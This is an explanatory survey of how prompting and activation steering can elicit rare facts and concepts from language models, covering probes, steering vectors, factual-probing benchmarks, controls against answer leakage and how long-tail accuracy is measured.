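# Prompting and steering as ways to elicit long-tail knowledge from language models

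## What are long-tail knowledge, prompting and steering?

Long-tail knowledge is knowledge of facts and concepts that rarely appear in a language model's training text. Models often get these wrong. For example, when asked "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" without web search, a model may name the wrong band instead of Oasis. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) uses this question to show that a wrong answer can have two different causes. The model may never have stored the fact, because its training text hardly mentioned the gig or because the model was too small to hold such details. Or it may have stored the fact, but this question didn't elicit it.

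The reversal curse is a well-known example of the second possibility. A model can correctly answer where Oasis played their first gig but fail when asked who played their first gig at the Boardwalk.

An accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error, but they need different remedies. When the model lacks the fact (a storage failure, or "encoding failure" in some papers), the developer needs more training data on the subject or a larger model. A recall failure, in which the model has the fact but doesn't produce it, calls for better elicitation. Elicitation is any way of getting a model to show knowledge or ability it already has, and includes both prompting and steering. Neither method can recover a fact the model lacks, unless it supplies the answer.

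### Rare facts and rare concepts

Web text mentions a small number of facts very often and most facts hardly at all, so a plot of frequency against rank drops steeply and then trails off in a long tail. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, note that the field has no agreed definition of long-tail knowledge, and they define it broadly. They include languages with little written material online, holidays in regions with a small web presence, rare diseases, local statutes, and events after the model's training data ends. Elicitation cannot recover knowledge of those later events, because the model cannot have stored it.

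Rare facts are harder for a model to store because they have less influence on its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Training changes the weights to make each passage slightly easier to predict, so a fact's expected effect on them is proportional to how often it appears. As Badhe and colleagues explain, later changes from common material also frequently overwrite the few that a rare fact provides. Models are less accurate on rarer facts, but that alone does not show whether the problem is storage or recall.

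Long-tail knowledge takes two forms, rare facts and rare concepts, which are easy to confuse. A rare fact is a checkable piece of information, such as where a little-known band first played, so a researcher can test it by asking a question and marking the answer right or wrong. A rare concept is a topic or idea that a text can express, such as landlord-tenant law. Researchers usually test for it by asking for a text and checking whether the concept appears and the text still makes sense. Success on one kind of test is little evidence of success on the other. A model might work landlord-tenant law into every reply and still give the wrong notice period for a particular city, while a model that gives the right period when asked might never raise the subject otherwise.

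### From a prompt to the next word

A language model computes with numbers, so it first splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model used in early steering experiments, each vector has 1,600 numbers.

These vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-2-XL has 48). Within a layer, a step called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network then transforms each token's vector separately. The layer adds its results to the vector it received and passes the sum on. The vectors at every stage are called the model's activations, and the running sum for a token is also called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks the next token,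 the program appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete.

Training sets a model's weights, which stay the same whatever the prompt. Activations exist only while the model runs, and they differ from prompt to prompt. Facts are stored in the weights, but whether the model outputs a fact depends on the activations the prompt produces and, to some extent, on the sampling rule. Many systems discard all but the most likely tokens before picking one. Badhe and colleagues point out that the correct token for a rare fact is often among those discarded, so a model can assign the right answer some probability and still have no chance of outputting it.

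### Changing the text or changing the activations

Prompting changes only the text that goes into a model, so anyone who can type to the model can do it. The user can add instructions or worked examples, or ask for thinking, which is text the model generates before its answer. Many recent models think by default. Where the software allows it, the user can also prefill the reply by writing its first tokens and letting the model continue. These methods also change the model's activations, but only through its normal processing of the text.

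Steering changes the activations directly while the model runs, and leaves the prompt and the weights alone. It requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders do not have for most of the strongest commercial models. The word needs some care, because some authors use "steering" for prompting too; *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) restricts it to changes in activations, and that narrower sense is the useful one when the aim is to compare the two. The basic operation, which Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, sets beside prompting and several kinds of fine-tuning, is a single addition:

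h' = h + αw

Here h is the activation vector for a token at some layer, w is the steering vector, α is a number that sets the strength, and h' is what the rest of the model receives in place of h. Steering also requires choosing the layer and the token positions.

Suppose a toy model's activations have only two numbers, which are the scores for the only two possible next words, "weather" and "rent". To turn scores into probabilities, the model raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total. If the activation h after the prompt "My friend and I talked about the" is (3, 1), "weather" gets 88% and "rent" gets 12%. Let w = (0, 1) be the direction for landlord-tenant law. With α = 1, the activation becomes (3, 2) and "rent" rises to 27%. With α = 4, it becomes (3, 5) and "rent" rises to 88%.

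The toy example also shows how steering usually goes wrong. With α at 40, the model will say "rent" after almost any prompt, even where it doesn't fit. In real models, finding the usable range takes some work. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* cites several papers that report high sensitivity to the strength, and a strength that suits one input often works poorly for the next. The vector here only raised a subject. It holds no information about how much notice a landlord must give, so if the steered model states the right period, that knowledge came from the weights.

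### Where steering vectors come from

The simplest way to make a steering vector is to subtract the activations for one text from the activations for a contrasting text. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Activation Addition*, needed only one pair of prompts. To build a "love" vector, they ran the model on "Love" and on "Hate" and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations at a chosen layer. They then multiplied the vector by a strength and added it at that layer while the model read "I hate you because". The model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" instead of the insult it gave without the vector. They searched for layers and strengths that worked, and found that middle layers worked best, typically with strengths between 3 and 15.

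A vector made from a single pair also captures any unrelated differences between the two texts. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues average the difference over many pairs of positive and negative examples, which should remove much of this unrelated variation. The resulting vector, called a difference in means, is the average activation for texts with the property minus the average for texts without it. One of their contrasts, between factual responses and hallucinated ones (fluent inventions), is close to the problem of rare facts. They add the vector at every token position after the user's prompt, with a positive strength to increase the behaviour or a negative one to reduce it.

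Another source is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a very large catalogue, each with its own direction. Researchers, or another language model, label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. The direction of a feature labelled "landlord-tenant law" can then serve as w, but this depends on the label being right. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) got better steering from SAEs when they used a supervised procedure to select and label the features.

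Researchers can also train the vector itself. They freeze the model, start the vector with arbitrary numbers, and adjust them step by step until the model produces a target output. Turner and colleagues describe earlier work that did this one sentence at a time and got frozen models to reproduce the sentences almost exactly. This is a poor test of knowledge, because the training could put the answer into the vector. A vector trained to make a model print that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk might succeed even if the model had never stored that fact.

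### Reading a property and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from activations. The researcher collects many activation vectors, labels each one (for instance, by whether the model's answer was correct), and trains the probe to predict the label. The usual linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the method's rise to studies that tested whether a layer's activations revealed grammatical categories, semantic roles or sentence length, which they often did. The survey adds that researchers still need to be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

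The weights of a linear probe form a direction, and many steering methods use it as a steering vector. But a direction that detects a property in the activations may not change the output when added to them. Suppose the toy model has a third number that is high whenever the text is a legal document, and neither word's score depends on it. A probe that reads only this number will identify legal documents perfectly, but adding 4 to it leaves the scores for "weather" and "rent" at 3 and 1.

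Real models show a milder version of this. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared a continuous family of directions while holding the side effects of steering fixed. In all six combinations of model and concept at the main layer, the direction that read the concept best was not the one that changed it best. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) measures this gap as an angle. The best directions for detecting and controlling output format nearly coincide, but those for hallucination are about 83° apart, so a push of length 1 along the detecting direction moves the activation only about 0.12 along the controlling one. Hallucination is the property that matters most for rare facts, where a wrong answer is often a fluent invention. However, the angle only describes the gap after the fact, and the paper denies that it predicts what will steer the model.

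It seems possible to close part of the gap. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) first identified the directions along which a change most affects later layers, then trained probes that could use only those directions. The restricted probes made substantially better steering vectors, especially in early and middle layers, while their median accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The ordinary probes had therefore relied on directions that were good for prediction but nearly useless for steering.

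*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which tested 24 families of two-way concepts, distinguishes two reasons that adding a steering vector can fail. The model's activations may not represent the concept, in which case no steering method can work, or they may represent it in a form that simple addition cannot use. Addition works when the concept lines up with the directions that the model's output step reads. Steering should also fail for facts that the activations do not represent, although the paper's result is about concepts.

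### The case for activation engineering in 2023

Turner and colleagues called their approach activation engineering, by analogy with prompt engineering, and hoped it would do more than change a model's tone. In a later revision, they proposed that models have an "elicitation overhang", a gap between what a model can do and what known methods bring out of it, and suspected that activation engineering would elicit more than prompts could. This was reasonable, because a prompt can reach only the activations that some text produces, while adding to the activations directly can reach others too.

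Their experiments measured changes of topic, sentiment and toxicity, but did not test that suspicion for facts. They used 29,774 fill-in-the-gap sentences to check that a vector for weddings did not damage the model's general knowledge. They did not examine whether a vector could supply an answer that the unsteered model had missed.

In July 2025, Wu advised anyone working on steering to start with a prompting baseline, since steering methods still lagged behind simple prompts on AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model's replies include a requested concept. He also disputed the common claim that steering saves computation, because even a 400-token prompt adds well under 1% to the computation once the context reaches a few thousand tokens. However, AxBench doesn't test whether steering can help a model state a fact that it has stored but otherwise fails to state.

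## What does a failed prompt show about what a model knows?

A closed-book question is one a model must answer from its weights, without search or supplied documents. A wrong answer shows only that the prompt failed, and another wording might have worked. A correct answer is better evidence that the model has stored the fact, unless the model guessed the answer or worked it out from other facts.

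A model can easily answer correctly without having stored the answer, either by guessing or by combining other facts. A model that has stored nothing about Jan van Krimpen can still guess from his surname that his native language is Dutch. A model that has stored a woman's employer and the location of that company's head office can infer the town she works in. Calderon and colleagues turn thinking off when they test for storage because thinking gives a model more opportunity to guess or infer the answer.

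### Accuracy as a lower bound

Early tests of stored facts used a single prompt for each kind of fact. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) introduced LAMA, a benchmark that turns each fact into a sentence with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___". The model ranks every word in a fixed vocabulary, and the benchmark treats a high rank for the right word as a sign that the model knows the fact.

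In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019), Jiang, Xu and colleagues pointed out that a model may have learned a fact from a sentence worded very differently from the test prompt. For example, a model that has read "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu, Hawaii" might still fail to complete "Barack Obama was born in". They concluded that accuracy with any one prompt is only a lower bound on what the model knows.

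"How Can We Know What Language Models Know?" looked for better prompts to raise the lower bound on what a model is shown to know. The researchers took Wikipedia sentences that contained both halves of a known fact and kept the words that linked them. They also paraphrased prompts by translating them into German and back. For each kind of fact, they picked the prompts that worked best on a separate set of facts. With BERT, an early Google model that fills gaps in text, the hand-written prompts got 31.1% of LAMA facts right, the best single prompts got 34.1%, and a weighted combination of prompts got 39.6%.

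One of their examples shows that changing a single word in a prompt can turn a failure into a success. Given "DirectX is developed by", BERT ranked Intel first with a probability of about 35% and Microsoft, the right answer, second with 11%. Given "DirectX is created by", it ranked Microsoft first. Microsoft's probability was still about 11%, so the second prompt succeeded only because Intel's had dropped to 10%.

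The lower-bound argument also has to allow for guessing. More than half of the people in LAMA's native-language questions speak French, so always answering "French" scores well on them. Jiang and colleagues found that always giving the most common answer for each kind of fact scored 22.0% overall. When they averaged over distinct answers, so that French counted no more than any other language, the same strategy scored 2.2%. A raw accuracy of 31.1% therefore doesn't mean that BERT had stored at least 31.1% of the facts.

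### How likely is it that a missed fact is stored?

What a failed prompt shows depends on how many facts of that kind the model has stored. As a made-up example, suppose a model fails on one in three of the facts it has stored and on every fact it hasn't.

A model might fail on a third of the facts it has stored and on all the facts it hasn't. If it has stored 900 out of 1,000 facts, it will fail on 300 of those and on the other 100, so 75% of its failures concern stored facts. If it has stored only 200, it will fail on about 67 of those and on the other 800, so only about 8% of its failures concern stored facts. The probability that a wrong answer concerns a stored fact therefore depends on how many of the facts the model has stored.

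This is Bayes' rule. If s is the share of facts the model has stored and f is the share of stored facts on which the prompt fails, then

P(stored | failure) = sf / (sf + 1 − s)

Trying a second wording helps, but less than it might seem. If the two wordings failed independently, the first model would miss 100 of its 900 stored facts both times, and a fact it missed twice would have a 50% chance of being stored, down from 75% for a fact it missed once. But a stored fact missed with one wording is probably more likely than average to be missed with the next, so the true figure would be between 50% and 75%.

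The chance that a missed fact is stored is harder to estimate for rare facts, because both inputs to the estimate may change. A model has probably stored fewer rare facts, which lowers the chance, but it may also fail more often to recall the ones it has stored, which raises it.

The same arithmetic applies to correct answers. If the model that has stored 200 facts out of 1,000 guesses right on 22% of the rest, it will answer correctly on about 133 stored facts and 176 unstored ones. The chance that a correctly answered fact is stored is then only 43%.

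### When the prompt supplies the answer

The opposite mistake is to credit the model with knowledge that came from the prompt. This mistake is obvious if the prompt contains the answer, and even giving the model the answer's first token reveals part of it. It is much less obvious when an automated search has picked the highest-scoring prompt.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, built such a method, OptiPrompt, and then tested whether its results could be trusted. OptiPrompt replaces the words of a prompt with trainable vectors. For each kind of fact, such as birthplaces, it adjusts them until BERT gives the right answers for 800 training examples. OptiPrompt reached 48.6% on LAMA, against 42.2% for AutoPrompt, an earlier method that searches for the best sequence of ordinary tokens.

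Zhong and colleagues found that training examples often help predict test facts even when none of those facts appear among them. Researchers had assumed that keeping the two sets separate would prevent this, because learning that Dante was born in Florence shouldn't tell anyone where John Donne was born. But many questions of one kind share an answer, and other answers can be guessed from the name in the question. For example, the Chevrolet Impala is made by Chevrolet, and anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. A simple classifier that used only the training examples and the words in each name got 24.6% of LAMA facts right without a language model.

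They then ran OptiPrompt on a copy of BERT with random weights, which had not been trained on any text. It still got 19.9% of the facts right, against 50.8% for the pretrained BERT on the same questions. Those correct answers must all have come from the examples used to train the prompts, mostly through prompts that made the network give the most common answer every time.

To see how much this mattered, they split the LAMA facts into an easy group and a hard group. The easy group held every fact that the name classifier could predict, or that a BERT with random weights or random word vectors could predict after training on the same examples. The hard group held the rest.

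| Facts | Hand-written prompts | Jiang and colleagues' prompts | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
| Hard | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| All | 31.1% | 34.1% | 42.2% | 48.6% |

OptiPrompt beat the hand-written prompts by 34 points on the easy facts and about 9 on the hard ones. So a large part of its advantage may come from teaching, but probably not all of it. AutoPrompt beat the hand-written prompts by only 2.4 points on the hard facts.

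Readable prompts can have the same problem. Changing "has the position of" to "has the position of a" made BERT answer "bishop" 50.9% of the time instead of 9.5%, when the correct share was 27.3%. When asked which continent Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, is on, BERT answered "Antarctica" with both AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt, because Antarctica was the answer to 72% of the continent questions in training. With the hand-written prompt it answered "Wales", which is true but was marked wrong in LAMA, where the expected answer was "Europe".

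These controls have limits. Prompts are harder to find for a random network than for a trained one, so testing on a random network can understate how much a method learns from its training examples. AutoPrompt scored 0% on the random BERT, yet for six kinds of fact it found prompts that made the real BERT give the most common answer more than 95% of the time. Zhong and colleagues also note that some other method might predict the "hard" facts from the training examples. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of this research, leaves open whether optimised prompts work because they resemble the model's original training text, which would be elicitation, or because they overfit the distribution of answers, which would not.

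### Eliciting and teaching by further training

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a model can start with the same score whether an ability is hidden or absent, and that fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, can raise the score in both cases. They propose measuring how much usable information the model absorbed from the examples.

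Their measure works like this. Before the model trains on each example, record how surprised it is by the right answer, in bits. (An answer with a probability of 50% costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of 100% costs nothing.) Add up these costs over all n examples, then subtract what n new examples would cost the finished model:

EDL = total cost during training − n × average cost on new examples

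EDL stands for excess description length. Suppose that training uses 100 yes-or-no questions and that the model starts with no idea, at 1 bit per question. If it is certain of every answer after five examples, the total cost is 5 bits, new examples cost nothing, and the EDL is 5. If it needs 60 examples, the EDL is 60. If the labels are coin flips, the model pays about 1 bit per question throughout and the same on new questions, so the EDL is about 0. (These numbers are invented too, but random labels do give an EDL near zero in the paper's analysis.)

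A large improvement from very few bits suggests elicitation but doesn't prove it. Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about a rule, so a model might learn something new from very little data. The measure is also poorly suited to individual rare facts because it averages over all inputs, and what the model learns about rare ones adds little to that average.

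### What a steering study needs to rule out

A steering vector trained to produce an answer, like an optimised prompt, can supply the answer itself rather than draw it out of the model. One check is to train a second vector to produce a wrong answer to the same question. If the second vector works equally well, the first vector's success is not evidence that the model knew the answer.

Building the vector from some facts and testing it on others is safer. But as OptiPrompt showed, this still leaves room for guessing, because a vector made from other people's birthplaces may push the model towards big cities. The researcher can test for this by adding invented people to the test set, with birthplaces assigned at random in the same proportions as the real answers. The model can't have stored these, so if steering raises accuracy by ten points on the real people and eight on the invented ones,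 most of the gain comes from guessing. This check misses guesses based on names, since random birthplaces break the link between an Italian name and an Italian city. To catch those, the researcher needs a classifier that is given only the names, like the one Zhong and colleagues used.

The study should also try random vectors of the same length. In the DirectX example, Microsoft came first because Intel fell, and a random vector could sometimes have the same effect. A real steering vector should recover more facts than random ones and gain more correct answers than it loses.

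Finally, the researcher should choose the layer and strength using facts outside the test set. If a study tries 20 strengths and counts a fact as recovered when any of them works, the steered model gets 20 chances to guess, so the unsteered model should get 20 attempts as well.

### Facts a model can recite but not use

With ordinary models, researchers rarely know exactly what the training text contained. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by writing the training text themselves. They invented 100,000 people and gave each one a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. The place of work followed from the employer, but they picked the rest at random, so the model couldn't work out one from another. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapted the same biographies, partly because they separate recall from reasoning.

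In the basic version, each person had one biography of six sentences, always in the same order. Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on only these biographies. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested them on the other half. The fine-tuning taught the models the question format without revealing any test answers.

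The models had memorised the biographies. Given the text leading up to a detail, they predicted its first token more than 99% of the time. But they correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the people in the test half. More than half of those correct answers were birth dates, which always directly followed the name in the biographies and which the models got right 33% of the time. Using a model over five times as large didn't solve the problem, nor did 1,350 passes over the training text or any of the fine-tuning settings.

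Probing the model's activations showed why. When the model had read only the start of a biography, a probe could identify the person's employer about 2% of the time, compared with 100% just before the employer's name. The model had learned to predict the employer from all the preceding text, including the birth date and university, and had hardly connected it with the person's name. A question that gives only the name therefore doesn't provide enough information for the model to recall the employer.

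Accuracy on the test half rose from 9.7% to 96.6% when each person had five biographies with different wording and shuffled sentences. Different wording alone raised it to 41%, and five shuffled copies of the same sentences raised it to 70%. With both changes, a probe could read all six details almost perfectly before the biography mentioned any of them.

This suggests that how easily a rare fact can be elicited from a model depends on more than how often it appears in the training data. A fact that many websites copy word for word from one page may be harder to elicit than one that appears in a few independent descriptions.

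Training on text about other things can also help a model recall a rare fact. Allen-Zhu and Li added five varied biographies for each of another 100,000 people, the "celebrities", to the training data and fine-tuned on questions about them. Accuracy for people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies hadn't changed. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead didn't help. The model seems to have learned from the celebrities to attach details to names, and then to have done the same for everyone.

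The timing of the questions mattered too. When the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into the training text from the start, the model answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though each person had only one biography. So the single biographies contained enough information, but the form in which the model stored it varied.

These experiments complicate the split between storage failures and recall failures. The model can complete the biographies, so it has stored the facts. But the only prompt known to bring out a person's employer is the biography up to the point where the employer appears, which someone who knows only the person's name can't write.

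### Later evidence that rote facts can be recovered

Facts that a model learned by rote can sometimes still be recovered. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had a model memorise invented facts in a fixed form, with a meaningless token in place of the relation. For example, "Gene Finley's mother is Cody Ross" became "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". The model went through 100 such facts for each of five relations 20 times. It then answered ordinary prompts about them with 36% accuracy.

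They then fine-tuned the model for one pass on 50 of the facts in each relation, using one ordinary prompt. Accuracy on the remaining facts rose to 76%. This is one of the cleaner demonstrations of elicitation by training. The fine-tuning couldn't have taught the model the remaining facts, because they were fictional and the fine-tuning data never included them. The model also hadn't simply learned to say the second name whenever it saw the first, because prompts about unrelated topics didn't start producing the answers.

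The result contradicts Allen-Zhu and Li less directly than it may seem to, because Wu and colleagues started with a model that had already read a great deal of ordinary text. Their rote sentences also put the answer almost next to the name, with no birth date or university in between for the model to rely on. Their findings suggest that repetition does no harm if the model ties the fact to the right name. More repetition even helped. In a test on book authors, a model that had seen each fact three times reached 35% on new wordings after the same kind of fine-tuning, while one that had seen each fact 20 times reached 98%.

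Varied wording helps, but with larger models and realistic text it doesn't guarantee the near-perfect scores seen with the synthetic biographies. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which a model with 70 billion weights was trained further on encyclopedia-style documents. The model recalled 62.7% of the facts, despite sophisticated rewriting of the text.

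### What "knows" can mean

Whether a model knows a fact also depends on how we define "know". The table applies four definitions to one fact, that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, using invented results with eight replies to each question.

| Definition of "knows" | Result | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers correctly once | Asked who played their first gig at the Boardwalk, the model says Oasis in 1 reply out of 8 | Known |
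| Answers correctly under every wording | It names the Boardwalk in 8 out of 8 replies when asked about Oasis, but names Oasis in only 1 out of 8 when asked about the Boardwalk | Not known |
| Recognises the answer | It picks Oasis from a list of four bands in 8 out of 8 replies | Known |
| Holds it in a readable internal state | A probe can read the venue from the activations for "Oasis", but not the band from those for "the Boardwalk" | Depends on where the probe looks |

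Accepting a single correct answer is a lenient test, especially when the model has many attempts and few plausible answers to choose from. Requiring a correct answer to every wording is a strict test, and each added wording makes it stricter. Calderon and colleagues use both. They count a fact as stored if the model usually gets it right in at least one of two prompts that include the original text leading up to it, and as known only if the model usually answers all four of their questions correctly, two in each direction.

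Recognition is easier than recall because the list includes the answer. The model only has to pick Oasis over three other bands, and a random choice would be right a quarter of the time. A recognition test is useful as an oracle test, which gives the model the correct answer to diagnose an error, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't write the list.

The readable-state definition depends heavily on the probe, although it looks the most direct. In the synthetic biographies, a probe could read Anya Briar Forger's employer just before the employer's name appeared, but could barely read it from her own name. A probe can also learn regularities in its training examples, as OptiPrompt did, so it needs similar controls.

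Readability and recall can differ in real models too. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, measured both for 70 kinds of fact in 11 models. For example, they tested how well a linear probe could read a city's continent from a model's activations, and how well the model could state it. Then they fine-tuned the model on arbitrary new labels, such as "crab" for places in Europe, without explaining the rule. They tested whether a model that had learned that Paris is "crab" would give Munich the same label.

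This correlated strongly with how easily the probe could read the original facts (0.87 to 0.92 within each model). It correlated less with how well the model could state them (0.63 to 0.74), and that correlation fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 once the researchers accounted for readability. Mehri and Schütze call facts that a model can state but not build on in this way "inert". Whether a model counts as knowing an inert fact depends on whether the test asks it to state the fact or to use it.

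Their probe is less suited to long-tail facts because it needs several examples of each answer. They kept only kinds of fact with at least five different answers and five subjects for each answer. Continents easily meet that condition, but the Boardwalk probably doesn't, because few well-known bands played their first gig there.

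## How is a model's coverage of rare facts and rare concepts tested?

Testing a model on rare facts requires knowing which facts are rare in its training text. The developers of most leading models keep that text private, and the public collections are too large to read. Researchers therefore estimate rarity from something they can count, and every such estimate is wrong for some facts.

### Estimating how rare a fact is

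The most direct estimate of how rare a fact is comes from counting the training documents that could have taught it to the model. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They found such documents with a program that recognises the names of people, places and other things, which took about three weeks to process 2.1 terabytes of text.

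Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about 10 relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Human annotators who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that those questions weren't inherently harder. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the documents that matched a sample of the questions. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had lost many documents, and both did badly on questions that had lost only a few.

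The count can be too high or too low. The researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions. Only 33% of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. A page can mention Dante and Florence without saying he was born there. The program also misses names, so the researchers treated a count of zero as a probable error and dropped those questions. That was reasonable, but it would also remove questions about facts that really were absent from the training text.

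When Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by document count in each of five public datasets, the rankings were similar, with pairwise correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. A public collection of text can therefore give a rough idea of which facts are rare in a private one.

Page views are a much easier way to estimate how rare a fact is. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used the monthly Wikipedia views of each question's subject. Their question set, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions on 16 kinds of fact, such as a film's director or a person's occupation. GPT-3 answered 35% of the full set correctly, but on the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, its davinci-003 version got only 19% right. Two much smaller GPT-Neo models, with 6 billion and 20 billion weights, got 15% and 16% of these right.

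Kandpal and colleagues found clearer gains from model size on rare facts. Even so, they estimated that BLOOM would need over 10^18 parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That estimate extrapolates nearly seven orders of magnitude beyond the largest model they tested, so it is a weak basis for a forecast.

The main problem with page views is that they measure the popularity of the subject, and a popular subject can have obscure facts. Many people read about Oasis, so this method would count the Boardwalk gig as common knowledge. Kandpal and colleagues found that the number of documents mentioning the subject no longer correlated with accuracy among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents.

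Guessing affects results on PopQA, as it did on LAMA. Models did well on questions about countries regardless of how obscure the subject was. On questions about directors, accuracy rose with the subject's popularity, as it should if the models were relying on memory.

A third approach sorts subjects into popularity tiers. In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) ranked films by number of IMDb votes and split the list into three tiers, each with a third of all the votes. The head had 767 films, the torso 4,113, and the tail about 7.5 million, or 99.94% of the films. They did the same for books, academic work and general knowledge, then wrote about 18,000 questions, divided roughly equally among the tiers.

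GPT-4, the best of the 16 models tested, answered 40.3% of the head questions, 33.4% of the torso questions and 19.0% of the tail questions. One of its errors shows how a model can give a common fact in place of a rare one. Asked who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996, it named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title. The right answer was Stuart Woods.

Head-to-Tail does not define "tail" the same way throughout. For general knowledge, where traffic figures were unavailable, it uses the number of recorded facts about each subject, which puts 83% of subjects in the tail. Like page views, the tiers apply to subjects and not to individual facts, so a head question can still ask for an obscure detail. This may partly explain why GPT-4 missed more than half of the head questions.

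### What a pooled score hides

Badhe and colleagues argue that common evaluation practices obscure how models behave on the tail. The simplest such practice is averaging over all the questions. GPT-4 scored 41.7% on Head-to-Tail's film questions, which averages 59.3% on the head, 55.0% on the torso and 10.9% on the tail. If the questions had been about films and film-makers chosen at random, it would have scored only 11% or 12%, because nearly all films and film-makers are in the tail. That lower score is closer to the share of film facts that GPT-4 could state, while 41.7% is closer to the accuracy a typical film fan would experience.

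A pooled score can also put two models in the wrong order. Suppose that a test has 1,000 questions, most of them about common facts, and that two models get these results:

| Facts | Questions | Model A correct | Model B correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common | 600 | 540 (90%) | 480 (80%) |
| Less common | 300 | 210 (70%) | 210 (70%) |
| Rare | 100 | 10 (10%) | 50 (50%) |
| All | 1,000 | 760 (76%) | 740 (74%) |

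Model A wins by two points overall, although Model B knows far more of the rare facts. The gap could be even wider than it looks. If guessing would get 10% of the rare questions right, Model A may not have stored any of those facts. For a model that guesses whenever it doesn't know, the share of facts it knows is

k = (a − g) / (1 − g)

where a is its accuracy and g is the success rate of guessing. For Model B, this gives (0.5 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or about 44%.

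The formula fails if the model sometimes declines to answer, so a test also has to report refusals. Sun and colleagues told models to reply "unsure" when they weren't confident. GPT-4 declined 36% of the head questions and 65% of the tail questions. As a result, it gave fewer wrong answers on the tail (15.9% of questions, versus 23.3% on the head), even though its accuracy halved. But of the questions it did answer, it got 46% wrong on the tail and 37% wrong on the head. Llama 2, an open model with 70 billion weights, declined less often on the tail, and about 86% of its answers there were wrong.

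Accounting for refusals is especially important when comparing elicitation methods. A steering vector that only made a model say "unsure" less often, or a prompt that told it to always answer, would raise its accuracy on rare facts because some of the extra guesses would be right.

A fair test should therefore report the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately for each frequency band, along with the score that guessing would get on the same questions. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024), for example, later reused the Head-to-Tail questions and reported, for each band, how often the right answer was among a model's top 5, 10 or 50 candidates.

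### How well do 2026 models do?

The scores discussed so far come from models released in 2023 or earlier. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu et al., 2026) tested 32 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Its benchmark, ElephantBench, covers facts on which sources disagree. For example, some web pages give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and others give 27 August, and the benchmark tests whether a model can recall both dates without searching.

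To find such facts, Pan and colleagues used only web pages with low quality scores, which developers often discard before training. They expected models to have had less exposure to the facts in these pages. A language model then compared pages that shared a topic or a name and marked pairs that gave incompatible information about the same thing.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote two questions for each of 4,127 of these conflicts, one that named the subject and one that only described it. A second model searched the web for independent support for each answer, and human reviewers made the final check. This left 1,094 of the 8,254 questions. They concern 402 separate disagreements, so the test covers fewer facts than it has questions.

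The prompt tells the model to state every value it recalls, and to admit it if it doesn't know. The researchers count a reply as complete recall if it includes all the verified answers and no incorrect one. Partial recall means that the reply includes at least one verified answer, but not all of them, and no incorrect one. Any other reply is failed recall. These are the results for some of the models, with thinking on:

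| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | 52.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
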